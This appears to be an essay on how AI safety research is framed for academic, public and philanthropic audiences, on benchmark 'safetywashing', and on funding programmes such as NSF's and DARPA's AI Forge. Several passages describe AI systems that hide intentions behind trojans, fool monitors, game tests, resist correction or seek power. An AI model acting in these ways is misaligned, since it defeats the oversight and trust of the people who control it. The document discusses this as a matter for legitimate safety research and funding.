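The best-documented case of reframing involves Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), which he wrote with Carlini and other colleagues, sets out research problems for an academic audience in machine learning (ML). Its arguments don't require any opinion about AGI. The researchers pointed to engineering disasters such as the 737 MAX. Boeing made unsafe design choices on the plane to keep pace with competitors, and two crashes killed 346 people. They also cited an estimate that engineers make about 75% of the most critical safety decisions early in a system's development, which is a reason to start now.

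In a comment for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest for safety researchers, Hendrycks explained that he and his co-authors had avoided phrases such as "AGI" so as not to alienate readers. They left existential risk implicit, hinted at it, or wrote "permanent catastrophe", a phrase that appears in an appendix ranking the problems by importance. Hendrycks wanted more than a third of ML researchers to work on safety and thought that research exclusively about AGI would never attract that many.

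In 2022 Hendrycks co-wrote an Effective Altruism Forum post, in the series Pragmatic AI Safety, that covers many of the same problems for people already worried about existential risk. It explains that much of the academic audience would not have been open to a full discussion of that risk.

Both versions include the problem of a model that behaves normally until it encounters a secret trigger. The academic paper calls this a backdoor and gives the example of a face-recognition system that controls entry to a building. An attacker has tampered with the system so that it admits anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. Attackers can plant a backdoor by posting a few doctored images or pieces of code on public websites where developers collect training data. The paper calls for methods to detect and remove backdoors.

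The forum post calls the same flaw a trojan and gives the attacker little importance. Researchers who learn to find planted trojans are practising to detect an AI that hides its intentions until nobody can stop it. Both versions rate the problem three out of three for importance, two for neglect and two for tractability (how much progress to expect). The forum post adds that few people associated trojans with safety, so a safety researcher could build a career studying them.

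The forum post also lists objections that the academic paper leaves out. Most trojans that researchers study just make a classifier give the wrong label, while an AI's own hidden behaviour might be far more complex and hidden in a different way, so a detector that finds planted trojans might miss it. This doesn't matter to a security engineer who is only concerned with planted backdoors. A detector could therefore fully meet the academic paper's standard and still be useless by the standard of the forum post.

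Hendrycks and colleagues still raised part of the larger worry in the academic paper. They discussed models that might learn to fool their monitors, and gave two precedents: digital organisms that evolved to play dead under observation, and Volkswagen cars designed to cheat emissions tests. But the choice of problems did change. Keeping AI systems from seeking power has its own entry in the forum post, with full marks for importance, but gets only a brief mention in the academic paper. The difference in audience probably explains some of this, though Hendrycks's views may also have changed in the months between the two.

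This caution about wording dates from 2021 and is less necessary now. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn still found that academics responded better to talk of control than of extinction, but in 2023 Hendrycks co-wrote a paper openly titled *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. Even on a narrower definition than Hendrycks's, safety papers made up about 8% of those at the leading ML conferences in 2026, so a reviewer has probably come across the subject before.

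### Stating the motive in a form

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) proposes a way for researchers to state their motive without rewriting the paper. They fill in an "x-risk sheet" (x-risk is short for existential risk), a questionnaire about their own study that they can attach to an otherwise ordinary paper. Seven of its fifteen items need a written answer, and the other eight are boxes to tick.

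Authors first explain how the work is meant to reduce existential risk, which failures it addresses directly, and which background factors it improves, such as a company's safety culture. They then describe a future scenario in which the research could prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life. Later they explain how it improves safety more than it improves general capability, and how it might make things worse. Most of the boxes are for admitting weaknesses, such as results that rest on strong assumptions or a method that companies under competitive pressure would avoid.

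Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in sheets for five published papers. One is on adversarial training, in which developers train an image classifier on pictures altered to fool it. In its sheet, they argue that a powerful AI might look for flaws in whatever model scores its behaviour, much as an attacker looks for flaws in a classifier, so similar training might protect the scoring model. They ticked the box for competitive pressure because the method makes classifiers more expensive to train and less accurate on ordinary pictures. They cited the same drawbacks to show that the paper was not capability research presented as safety research.

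Another sheet covers a paper Hendrycks had co-written, which used 25 text adventure games to test whether AI agents behave morally. It discloses that, to run the experiments, the team made a popular software library more efficient, which helped general AI research a little. According to the sheet for a paper on detecting trojans, the work might be irrelevant if hidden behaviour in advanced AI looks very different from today's trojans. The 2021 paper had left out this objection, so the form can restore points that are dropped when researchers write for a different audience.

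A sheet separates the experiment from the argument for its importance, so a reviewer can accept one and doubt the other. Its weakness is that authors assess their own work, and a long enough story can connect almost any ML project to a catastrophe. Hendrycks and Mazeika reject the demand for a direct connection, arguing that accidents in complex systems have many diffuse causes, so better monitoring tools or cheaper safety features also count. Safety engineers have good reason to think this way, but they can learn from real accidents, whereas nobody can check a story about existential catastrophe against a past case. The sheet's questions about capability are more useful because researchers can answer them with measurements.

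### The same study for three readers

The following invented example concerns goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In 2021, writing for academics, Hendrycks and colleagues used the term "competent errors" for much the same thing. Their example was a digital assistant that knows how to book a flight with a credit card but picks the wrong destination.

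Imagine a team that trains a simulated warehouse robot. The conference abstract might read as follows, with the part that should stay constant in italics:

> Agents trained by reward can fail in new conditions without losing skill, and average reward does not distinguish this from ordinary incompetence. *We trained a simulated robot to carry parcels to a loading bay marked by a yellow light, then moved the light. In 1,000 new layouts, it took the parcel to the light instead of the bay in 62% of trials and got lost in 7%. Moving the light in one of every twenty training layouts cut wrong deliveries to 11%. We tested only one type of agent, in simulation.* We propose that researchers report the two kinds of failure separately.

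A summary for a public funder such as the US National Science Foundation, which also considers a project's benefits to society, could keep the italicised sentences and change what surrounds them:

> Robots and software assistants increasingly work in places where their designers never tested them. A machine that does the wrong task well can be worse than one that breaks down, because it can do damage before anyone notices. *(The same four sentences go here.)* We will find out whether the remedy works on physical robots, and publish a free test that manufacturers can run before they sell a product.

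For a philanthropic funder concerned about AGI, the team might write:

> A very capable AI that had learned the wrong goal might behave well until its circumstances changed and then resist correction. If it were powerful enough, the harm could be permanent. *(The same four sentences go here.)* We will test whether this failure becomes more or less common as agents become more capable. If it becomes rarer, that will be a reason to spend less on the problem.

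The method, the figures and the limitations are the same for all three readers. The limitations are the most likely to be lost, because a simulated robot is very far from a permanent catastrophe and a team that wants a grant may be tempted to leave out "only in simulation". The strength of the claim must also stay the same. The experiment shows that the robot went to the light, but not that it wanted the light, much less that it deceived anyone.

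The proposals promise different experiments, as well as differing in vocabulary and motive. If both funders agree, the team owes them two projects. Spending the public grant on the philanthropist's question would break a promise, even though the two applications share most of their evidence. The team can check for consistency by imagining each reader seeing all three texts. The conference reviewers might be surprised by the third, but they should find nothing in it that contradicts the first.

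### Philosophy, economics and law

A philosopher could ask what makes it true that the robot's goal was the light rather than the bay, when both goals fit everything it did in training. That is a question about agency, and reviewers at a philosophy journal can judge the answer without holding any view on AGI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count work on whether AI systems are agents as part of AI safety, partly because agency matters to the argument that advanced systems will be dangerous. The warehouse experiment would serve as an illustration, and the philosophical argument would not depend on its percentages.

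An economist would recognise goal misgeneralization as a principal–agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose interests may differ. An employer who can't observe everything a worker does might pay a bonus for something measurable, which works until conditions change and the measure no longer tracks what the employer wants. The economist could work out which contracts work best when that happens. But standard models take the worker's preferences as given, so even an excellent economics paper could leave out the question of how training produced the wrong preferences.

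A lawyer could ask who should pay when a product passes every required test and then causes damage by competently doing the wrong task. Courts already ask whether a product was defective and whether the maker could have foreseen the harm. This framing is useful for warehouse accidents but not for extinction, because the threat of a lawsuit is no deterrent when nobody would be left to sue. A lawyer concerned mainly with catastrophe would do better to write about licences, insurance or duties that apply before release.

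### When ordinary research looks like safety

People can use the same freedom in describing their work to present ordinary capability research as safety research. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which Hendrycks also co-authored, tested how easily this can happen with benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models.

The team first collected scores for 26 chat models on twelve benchmarks of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They used principal component analysis to combine each model's scores into one number, which they called its capabilities score. This method finds the weighted average on which the models differ most, and here it captured about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation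 of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated and −1 that they are reversed.

| What the benchmark is meant to measure | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising systems that know more than the supervisor | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
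| Avoiding discrimination in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Not just telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP (biosecurity) | −0.88 |

For comparison, the ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. A safety benchmark that reaches 0.8 is therefore at least as closely related to general ability as a typical ability test is. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were highly correlated with capability, so a company could improve its scores by training a bigger model and advertise the result as progress on safety. The negative correlations are as important, because more capable models flattered users more and knew more that could help someone build a weapon.

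One of the study's examples shows how the choice of formula can cause this. Calibration means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose one model gives every answer 70% confidence and gets 70% right, which is perfect calibration. Another gives every answer 95% confidence but gets 90% right, so it is overconfident. Researchers often use the Brier score, on which lower is better. In a simple version, it is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, plus accuracy multiplied by the error rate. The first model scores 0 + (0.7 × 0.3) = 0.21, and the second scores 0.05² + (0.9 × 0.1) = 0.0925. The overconfident model gets the better score because it is right more often. Among the chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with only 0.20 for a measure of the confidence gap alone.

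Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a safety benchmark should report its correlation with capability. They also advise researchers to concentrate on problems that bigger models alone won't solve.

### How far the criticism reaches

Readers objected to the method in replies to *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the team's summary of the study. One pointed out that newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety work, so capability and safety would rise together even if the safety work caused all the improvement in safety. If developers began removing knowledge of weapons from their best models, the strong negative correlation on the benchmark for that knowledge could turn positive. A researcher could also lower a correlation by picking models with unusual safety training.

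One of the study's authors agreed that the correlations don't establish a cause and depend on which models and ability tests the team chose. The author defended them as a practical starting point for guessing which problems will persist as models grow, and suggested comparing only models trained with similar methods. Another reader asked why the study stressed correlation when the size of the improvement also matters. If every model scores between 50% and 51%, a company can claim little progress even if the correlation is perfect. The author largely agreed.

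Later work gives more reason to be careful with small samples. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four benchmarks for AI agents. One of them, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell if an agent's recorded actions were unsafe. The correlation between models' ability to recognise harmless records and their general knowledge was 0.85 across the first nine models but 0.16 across twenty. Two safety benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but 0.02 across eighteen. Ren and colleagues used a better sample of 26 chat models. Their exact figures are for models available in 2024 and are now out of date, but their procedure is still useful.

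Wang and colleagues also found that R-Judge's main score rewards a program that answers "unsafe" every time. This program scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models they compared, all of which could tell safe from unsafe to some extent. So a safety benchmark can have problems unrelated to capability, and a low correlation with capability doesn't make it good, as Ren and colleagues also acknowledge.

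The study's data don't fully support its broader conclusion, that alignment theory is a "counterproductive paradigm" for guiding research. The study tested alignment with benchmarks that reward answers people like, and people like intelligent assistants. Someone who fears that an AI will pursue the wrong goal when conditions change would not expect MT-Bench to detect this. The high correlation shows that the benchmark is a poor test for that problem, but doesn't show that worrying about the problem misguides research. The study is more persuasive about the limits of verbal arguments. Equally plausible arguments suggested that every kind of robustness to attack was separate from capability, but measurement showed that only some kinds were.

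The criticism also applies to the invented warehouse team, whose varied training cut wrong deliveries from 62% to 11%. That training might have made the robot better at everything. If the robot also got lost less often, part of the gain probably came from improved general ability. The team could check this by testing agents of different skill levels and comparing varied training with an equal amount of additional ordinary training. Both safety researchers and sceptical reviewers would want to know the answer.

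Part of a safety problem can also be lost when an established discipline adopts it. Adversarial robustness had become a huge subject by 2022, with one paper cited more than 10,000 times. But the Pragmatic AI Safety post reported the criticism that most of this work dealt with particular small changes to images and neglected more important attacks. "Scalable oversight" first referred to the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Ren and colleagues complain that people increasingly use the term for methods that make a model better at mathematics.

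A researcher who describes catastrophic risk through a standard benchmark, the format that ML reviewers like best, may also leave out the severity that makes the risk catastrophic. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and finds that 79% reduce safety to a pass or fail rate without regard to severity. On such a test, a rude answer and help with a bioweapon can each count as one failure.

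### Relabelling and omission

Relabelling means calling existing work "safety" without changing the work, and the label is sometimes accurate. The x-risk sheet for adversarial training relabels a paper by other people and includes an argument that readers can examine. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count research as safety research if it aims to reduce harm, so in their view work on bias, misinformation or privacy has always belonged to the field. They argue that the label matters because it affects who gets money, whom governments consult and which researchers read one another's work.

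Ren and colleagues propose a different test, which requires safety research to improve safety separately from capability. A sincere attempt to make models more truthful that only makes them more knowledgeable counts as safety research by its aim but fails this test. The effect matters more to a funder, because good intentions alone don't reduce risk. The effect is hard to know in advance, but an applicant can at least say which harm the project addresses and how to tell if it only improved capability.

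Ren and colleagues list three ways that safetywashing arises: people treat anything from a famous safety team as safety research, companies want to look responsible, and researchers rewrite applications to please grantmakers. The last incentive can lead researchers to feign worry or indifference, depending on the funder. A capability researcher might add a paragraph about extinction for a philanthropist, and an AGI safety researcher might tell a sceptical agency that warehouse accidents are what matters. Either application is dishonest if the applicant doesn't believe the reason given, even if every number is correct.

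Leaving out a reason for doing the work is different from inventing one. Nobody expects a paper to list all its authors' motives, which may include curiosity and the need for a job. Ren and colleagues, for example, opened their preprint's abstract with growing interest in AI safety, but opened the conference abstract for the same study with the relation between benchmark scores and model size. The conference schedule listed the study under a different title, *Quantifying the Bitter Lesson*. A reader of either version could find the same experiment and judge it fairly.

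Leaving out a fact is deceptive when people reasonably rely on being told it. Readers of a paper rely on its account of the method, data, limitations and funding. Funders also rely on the stated purpose, because they are deciding what to pay for, and students who join the project rely on the supervisor's account of where it is going. Researchers can leave AGI out of a paper on backdoors without deceiving anyone, though they would be lying if they denied that motive when a colleague asked. Taking a grant to secure face-recognition systems while planning to spend it on research into a model's own hidden goals deceives the funder.

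By this standard, the 2021 paper was honest. Its authors gave true and sufficient reasons, and its acknowledgements name a fellowship that Hendrycks held from Open Philanthropy. Hendrycks publicly explained the omission. Even so, an academic who discovers that the authors chose their words to avoid putting people off may read the next paper with more suspicion.

### Does the motive matter to the result?

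The best reason to leave the motive out is that a result should stand without it. A backdoor detector works equally well whether its designer worries about crime or human extinction. Many conferences hide authors' names for a similar reason, so that reviewers judge the work and not the person. A sceptic who rejects a sound experiment because its author worries about extinction makes the same mistake as a sympathetic reviewer who accepts a weak one for that reason.

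The objection is that motives affect which questions people ask, and readers can't tell from a result which questions nobody asked. The two versions of Hendrycks's list are evidence for this, since one treats preventing AI from seeking power as a major problem and the other mentions it only in passing. Motives also affect which tests people run and when they stop. A team that expects models to deceive may keep changing the instructions it gives them until one does, while a team that expects good behaviour may stop after the first reassuring result. Both teams could report their figures truthfully and still give a misleading impression of how common deception is.

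The defence is right about whether a finding is true, but it doesn't answer the objection about how much the finding matters and how representative it is. Researchers can meet much of that objection by reporting how they chose their tests, how many they tried and which ones showed nothing. This protects readers better than an admission of the team's fears, which wouldn't tell them whether the team had tried two sets of instructions or two hundred. But some choices make little sense without the motive. A paper on backdoors in face recognition doesn't need to mention AGI, but one that tests whether a model will sabotage its own replacement has to explain why anyone would look for that. Few reviewers would be convinced by an explanation based on product quality.

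## Who funds the work, and what does each funder ask for?

Public agencies, philanthropic donors and AI companies all pay for AGI safety research in universities, and they often want the same experiments for different reasons. American agencies have asked for research that makes AI systems dependable and, since 2025, research that serves national security. Most philanthropic money comes from a small group of donors, and the biggest donors ask whether a project will make very powerful AI less dangerous. Tenure committees probably value public grants more, but one of the newest American programmes pays for only twelve months at a time.

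### The National Science Foundation's programme

In February 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of academic computer science, opened a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems and planned to spend $20 million on it over two years. A learning-enabled system is one with a part that learns from data, such as a self-driving car. NSF's partners were Open Philanthropy, which had paid for Berkeley's safety centre, and Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to the programme and listed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI.

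NSF's 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, covers a good deal of what people who worry about AGI study, though its description of the research never mentions AGI, extinction or alignment. NSF wanted systems that could cope with extreme events and "unknown unknowns", and better ways to inspect a model's internal logic for behaviour that ordinary testing would miss. Alongside crashes and wrong predictions, it listed "competently achieving unintended objectives" among the failures to prevent. That is close to a definition of goal misgeneralization, the flaw in the invented warehouse robot example. An engineer worried about power grids and a researcher worried about superintelligence could both reasonably have applied under that phrase.

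NSF turned away proposals that applied existing machine learning without addressing safety, and proposals that made a system safer mainly by making it more accurate on standard tasks. The second criterion is roughly the test that Ren and colleagues proposed a year later in *Safetywashing*. NSF also excluded research on securing systems against attackers.

That last exclusion would probably have disqualified a proposal that presented research on hidden triggers as a security problem, although that framing is safer in most of computer science and Dan Hendrycks used it for academic readers. A study of unintended aims that a model picks up without an attacker's involvement was in scope.

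NSF required applicants to say in plain English what "safe" meant for their system, state the conditions under which the system would be safe, and test that claim. They could ask for up to $800,000 over three years, or up to $1.5 million over four. Proposals for the larger grants had to include experiments on an actual learning system, or NSF would return them without review. These terms suit robustness and formal verification, but they are much harder to meet in agent foundations, where there is often no system to test.

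By mid-2024 NSF had announced 11 projects worth $10.9 million, about what it had planned to spend in one of the two years. Most concern robots, vehicles, power systems or reinforcement learning. For example, a University of Virginia team proposed to stress-test self-driving software with rare but realistic road scenarios. Only two project summaries are plainly about generative AI. One, from Harvard, is titled "A Theoretical Lens on Generative AI Safety: Near and Long Term" and aims for mathematical assurance that systems won't stray from their intended behaviour. The other, from UCLA and the University of Illinois, mentions aligning AI with human values in the same sentence as preventing bias and discrimination.

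The call was broad enough to include AGI safety, but most of the winners seem likely to have studied dependable machines anyway. So whether Open Philanthropy's money was well spent depends on how well methods for cars and power grids work for much more capable systems, which nobody knows yet.

The arrangement was unusually good for an untenured professor because a tenure committee would see an ordinary NSF grant, although winners had to credit the donors in their publications. NSF normally sends a proposal to three to ten outside experts. It ran the review and chose the winners itself. The donors could only observe and read anonymised reviews, and their employees could not take part in any proposal, even unpaid. Applicants still faced the usual risk that reviewers would mark down unfamiliar work.

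NSF has since archived the call. The programme's $10 million a year was small compared with the more than $700 million the agency now puts into AI annually.

### What happened to the word "safety"

The programme's name would be awkward to propose today. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Axios (2025) reported that staff of the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had not been invited. Most of them were still on probation, and the administration was dismissing probationary employees across the government. Within days, Britain renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to Fortune (2025), the institute said it would stop working on social questions such as bias and disinformation.

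WIRED reported in March 2025 that NIST had rewritten the research agreement for outside scientists who work with the US AI Safety Institute. The new version dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them, and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". Whitford (2025) wrote in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that by April this instruction had begun to reach government scientists and their partners.

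In June 2025, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, dropped "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CIO Dive reported his complaint that national security had long been a pretext for "censorship and regulations". NIST (2025) described the new centre as industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI.

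People disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) argued at Harvard's Kennedy School that the new name marked a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation and speed. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, from an advocacy group, instead describes the change as a new name for the same core mission.

Evidence since then supports both sides. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards so that the testers could see what the models were capable of. Transformer reported that the centre's head of safety was the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. However, the work now concentrates on national security, and NIST has dropped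 "safety" from another name. Its AI Safety Consortium, a group of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations, became the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium in 2026. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* lists the consortium's new task groups, including one on risks and impacts and one on chemical and biological security.

The vocabulary changed again on 29 September 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their communications. The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, does not affect existing grants and keeps the old legal definition for now. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, that definition covers machine systems that make predictions,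 recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people, so the new term officially includes programs that recommend films. The lawyers at Mondaq expect the term to appear in calls for proposals.

NSF's main AI page, *Super Intelligence*, now dates the agency's investment in "super intelligence research" to the early 1960s. The page's link to current funding still ran a search for "artificial intelligence". CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

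For twenty years, the word "superintelligence" was likely to make computer scientists stop listening, but the American government now uses it for AI as a whole. This doesn't make research on superintelligence in Bostrom's sense any easier to fund, because the term is now too broad to identify a particular capability. Applicants have to describe the capability they mean. They also can't infer an agency's interests from its vocabulary, because the terms have changed while the topics have continued.

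### AI Forge

The best evidence for that is AI Forge, a programme that funds university research on interpretability, AI control (keeping a system within the limits people set for it) and robustness to attack. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, launched it with NSF on 1 June 2026, in collaboration with CAISI. The administration's AI Action Plan had called for such a programme in July 2025, a month after the safety institute was renamed. The official reason, given in DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), is that companies neglect problems that matter to national security but have no immediate market.

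Eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies met in January 2026 to settle the topics. The resulting roadmap, DARPA's *AI Forge*, sets out 15 challenges. The interpretability challenges include predicting a model's failures and explaining the actions of AI agents. The control challenges cover steerability, containment and evaluations that predict how an agent will perform in use. The robustness challenges cover tampered training data, adaptive attackers and groups of interacting agents.

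In some ways the roadmap is more explicit about AGI safety's concerns than NSF's 2023 call was. It uses the term "goal misgeneralization" and warns that an agent's learned goals may diverge from what its operator intends, and that a capable agent may notice a test and game it. It also addresses keeping "meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems". This official document adopted the field's own vocabulary after the word "safety" had been dropped, whereas NSF had used plainer engineering terms while the word was still welcome. The roadmap also lists the hidden triggers that NSF excluded in 2023, because a national security programme has to account for attackers.

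DARPA at first spoke of one-year projects costing from $750,000 to $3 million or more. The rules for the first round were tighter:

- Only American universities and military academies could lead a project, and each could submit one five-page proposal.
- The budget could not exceed $1.5 million, including overhead. Applicants estimated their computing needs separately, outside that total.
- The principal investigator, who leads the project, had to be a US citizen or permanent resident and give it at least a fifth of their working time for the full twelve months.
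- Teams had to release what they produced under a permissive open-source licence.

These details come from *About AI Forge*, a site by GovSignals, the contractor that runs the programme's online platform. Riverside Research, a non-profit, collects the proposals. A governing council then invites some of the teams to a "Pitch Day" and picks the winners.

The limit of one proposal per university could matter a great deal to a researcher with sceptical colleagues, who may have to win an internal competition before any outside expert sees the idea. A well-known robustness group at the same university will often seem more likely to win funding. Universities had to reply as institutions even to DARPA's first inquiry, which drew nearly 130 responses. University of Colorado Boulder's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information* told staff that they could not submit individually and gave them until 16 June,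 about two weeks after the launch, to describe their work in 250 words. The national-security wording helps, though, because a vice-president for research can endorse a proposal on AI control without believing in AGI.

Under the citizenship rule, an assistant professor on an H-1B work visa may serve as technical lead but not as principal investigator or co-investigator, the roles that a tenure file records. Foreign students can take part if they get approval before the pitch.

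Some researchers will object to the purpose. DARPA hopes the results will speed the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies, and the roadmap opens with AI in "warfighting". Critch's old argument that better techniques hasten deployment applies directly, since the funder wants faster adoption. The reply is that armed forces are adopting AI anyway, and a military system that ignores its operators is among the worst kinds to have. Either view is defensible.

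The first round had closed by August 2026, and GovSignals then showed no active projects. The programme has since published topics for a second round and promised a schedule for 23 October. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine topics under four headings, up from three headings. The topics include control of AI that does research autonomously. The new heading, AI assurance, includes checking scientific results from systems that exceed human expertise. The sponsor also faced a change of officials. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that the administration planned in October to move three senior people from CAISSI to the White House.

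### Longer public grants

Other public grants last longer and have more general aims. In October 2026, a Rutgers-led team won $7.5 million over five years from the Defense Department to combine machine learning with logical reasoning. *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation* (Ventsias, 2026) puts the University of Maryland's share at up to $1.4 million and describes the aim as AI that is more reliable and better able to explain its conclusions. DARPA has a similar programme, CLARA, which *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026) describes as a search for "high-assurance" AI whose conclusions people can verify by logical proof. NSF also said in August 2026 that researchers could request up to five years of support for long-term work where the science justified it, ExecutiveGov reported.

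None of these is an AGI safety programme. A researcher in formal verification could apply to them without misrepresenting the work, but someone who studies whether models deceive their developers would have to change the research question to fit, which carries risks.

### Philanthropic donors

Transformer reports that federal agencies have limited interest in alignment research, and that most organisations in the field turn to donors who worry about transformative AI. AI Forge has since weakened the first claim.

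The largest such donor is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. According to Transformer, it had by then given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups "navigating transformative AI", including universities, individual researchers and non-profits. That is around $100 million a year, or ten times the planned annual budget of NSF's programme. The comparison slightly overstates the difference, because much of the money went to work that NSF would never fund, such as policy and training. Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder, which if anything makes the article more believable, since it is largely a complaint about the field's reliance on a few donors.

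Coefficient asks for almost the reverse of what NSF asked for. Applicants can be vague about industrial benefits but must plausibly explain how their work would reduce the danger from very capable AI. Coefficient can also fund a subject before any panel of specialists exists, as it did with Berkeley's centre in 2016. In early 2025, when it was still called Open Philanthropy, it invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them.

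The Future of Life Institute, which distributed Elon Musk's money in 2015, has since supported students directly. Its doctoral fellowship, named after the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin, was set up to cover five years of tuition and living costs. The full title includes the words "AI Existential Safety", and applicants had to explain how their research related to it. Fellows get unusually secure funding, and future committees that read their CVs will see that it was for work on existential safety.

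Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, asks for research closer to ordinary science. In early 2025 it gave $10 million to 27 projects on what it called the science of AI safety, including work on better ways to test models. A sceptical colleague would find little to object to in most of these projects.

### Britain and the companies

In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute, which had earlier dropped "safety" from its name, launched the Alignment Project with £15 million. It offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million to researchers in Britain and abroad, some of whom also got access to computing power. This may be the most convenient funding available to academics, because a government selects the recipients and applicants don't have to disguise their subject. The institute's priorities can still change with a new government or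 budget.

AI companies also give grants, and these have been the least predictable. In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million for outside research on aligning superhuman systems, in grants of $100,000 to $2 million, plus one-year fellowships for graduate students. The team behind the scheme broke up five months later. Companies can also provide access to their models, which no foundation can, and a small grant of credits may be all that an evaluation project needs. Testing the donor's own product creates an obvious conflict of interest. A committee will want to know whether the company could delay or veto publication, so the applicant should settle that in writing before taking the money.

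### What each grant is worth to a career

In the table, italics mark an editorial judgement.

| Funder | How long? | Overhead | Weight with a tenure committee | What could end it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (closed) | Up to 3 or 4 years | No special limit | *High: experts outside the field's circle reviewed it* | The programme ended |
| AI Forge | 12 months | Inside the $1.5 million cap | *Probably high, but too new to be sure* | *New topics every six months, or a change of policy* |
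| Defence grants like the one to Rutgers | 5 years | *Usual federal rate* | *High, though shared among several universities* | *A change of defence priorities* |
| Coefficient Giving | Varies, with 5 years for Berkeley's centre | *Low* | *Mixed: a large sum impresses, the lack of a familiar review panel does not* | *One donor's change of mind* |
| Future of Life Institute fellowship | 5 years | *Little or none* | *Helps the student more than the adviser* | *Little, once awarded* |
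| Company grants | *Often a year* | *Low or none* | *Modest, and open to suspicion* | *A reorganisation* |

Overhead is the extra that a funder pays towards buildings, administration and other shared costs, and universities want more of it than researchers do. American research universities negotiate a rate with the government, often above 50% of a project's direct costs, whereas many foundations pay 10% or 15%.

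Suppose a federal agency pays 55% overhead, a foundation pays 10%, and a project costs $300,000 before overhead. The agency would pay $465,000, of which the university would keep $165,000. The foundation would pay $330,000, and the university would keep $30,000 for housing the same research. A dean therefore has a good reason, unrelated to AGI, to prefer the federal grant.

When the total is fixed, though, a lower overhead rate is better for the researcher. A $1.5 million grant leaves about $968,000 for research at a 55% rate and about $1,364,000 at a 10% rate. AI Forge's cap is therefore less generous than it looks, although its separate provision for computing partly offsets this.

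There is less evidence about prestige, because committees rarely explain how they weigh one grant against another. They plausibly give the most credit to grants whose winners were chosen by independent experts, as at NSF. A programme officer at a foundation may know AGI safety far better than an NSF panel does, but a chemist on the college committee has no way to tell.

### A five-year student on a one-year grant

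Short grants cause the most trouble when they pay for people. If an assistant professor uses a twelve-month award to hire a doctoral student who costs $80,000 a year in stipend, tuition and benefits, the award covers only the first year. The professor has promised, at least implicitly, to find another $320,000 for the remaining four years.

The search for funding has to begin almost at once. NSF tries to decide within six months of a deadline, so an application for money starting in September 2028 has to be in by about February. By then the student will have spent five months there, mostly in classes, and will have no results to put in the proposal. AI Forge expects to issue a call about every six months, but the university can put forward only one project each time. AI Forge's topics will also have changed by then, and at that pace they could change ten times during a doctorate.

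The risk of losing funding builds up quickly. Suppose the professor has a 70% chance of replacing the money each year. The chance of doing so four years in a row is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. With two independent sources, each with a 70% chance, the professor has a 91% chance of getting money from at least one each year, and the four-year chance rises to about 69%. A three-year grant with a 70% chance of a two-year successor gives about the same chance of continuous funding, with far less paperwork.

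A student whose grant runs out can usually stay in the program. The department may offer teaching, which pays the stipend but takes up perhaps half the working week. More often, the adviser moves the student to a project that still has money. A student who came to study deception in language models might spend the third year on sensor failures in drones because the adviser promised that work to the remaining funder. The student can still finish the doctorate, but stops doing AGI safety research. Some students will leave for a company instead.

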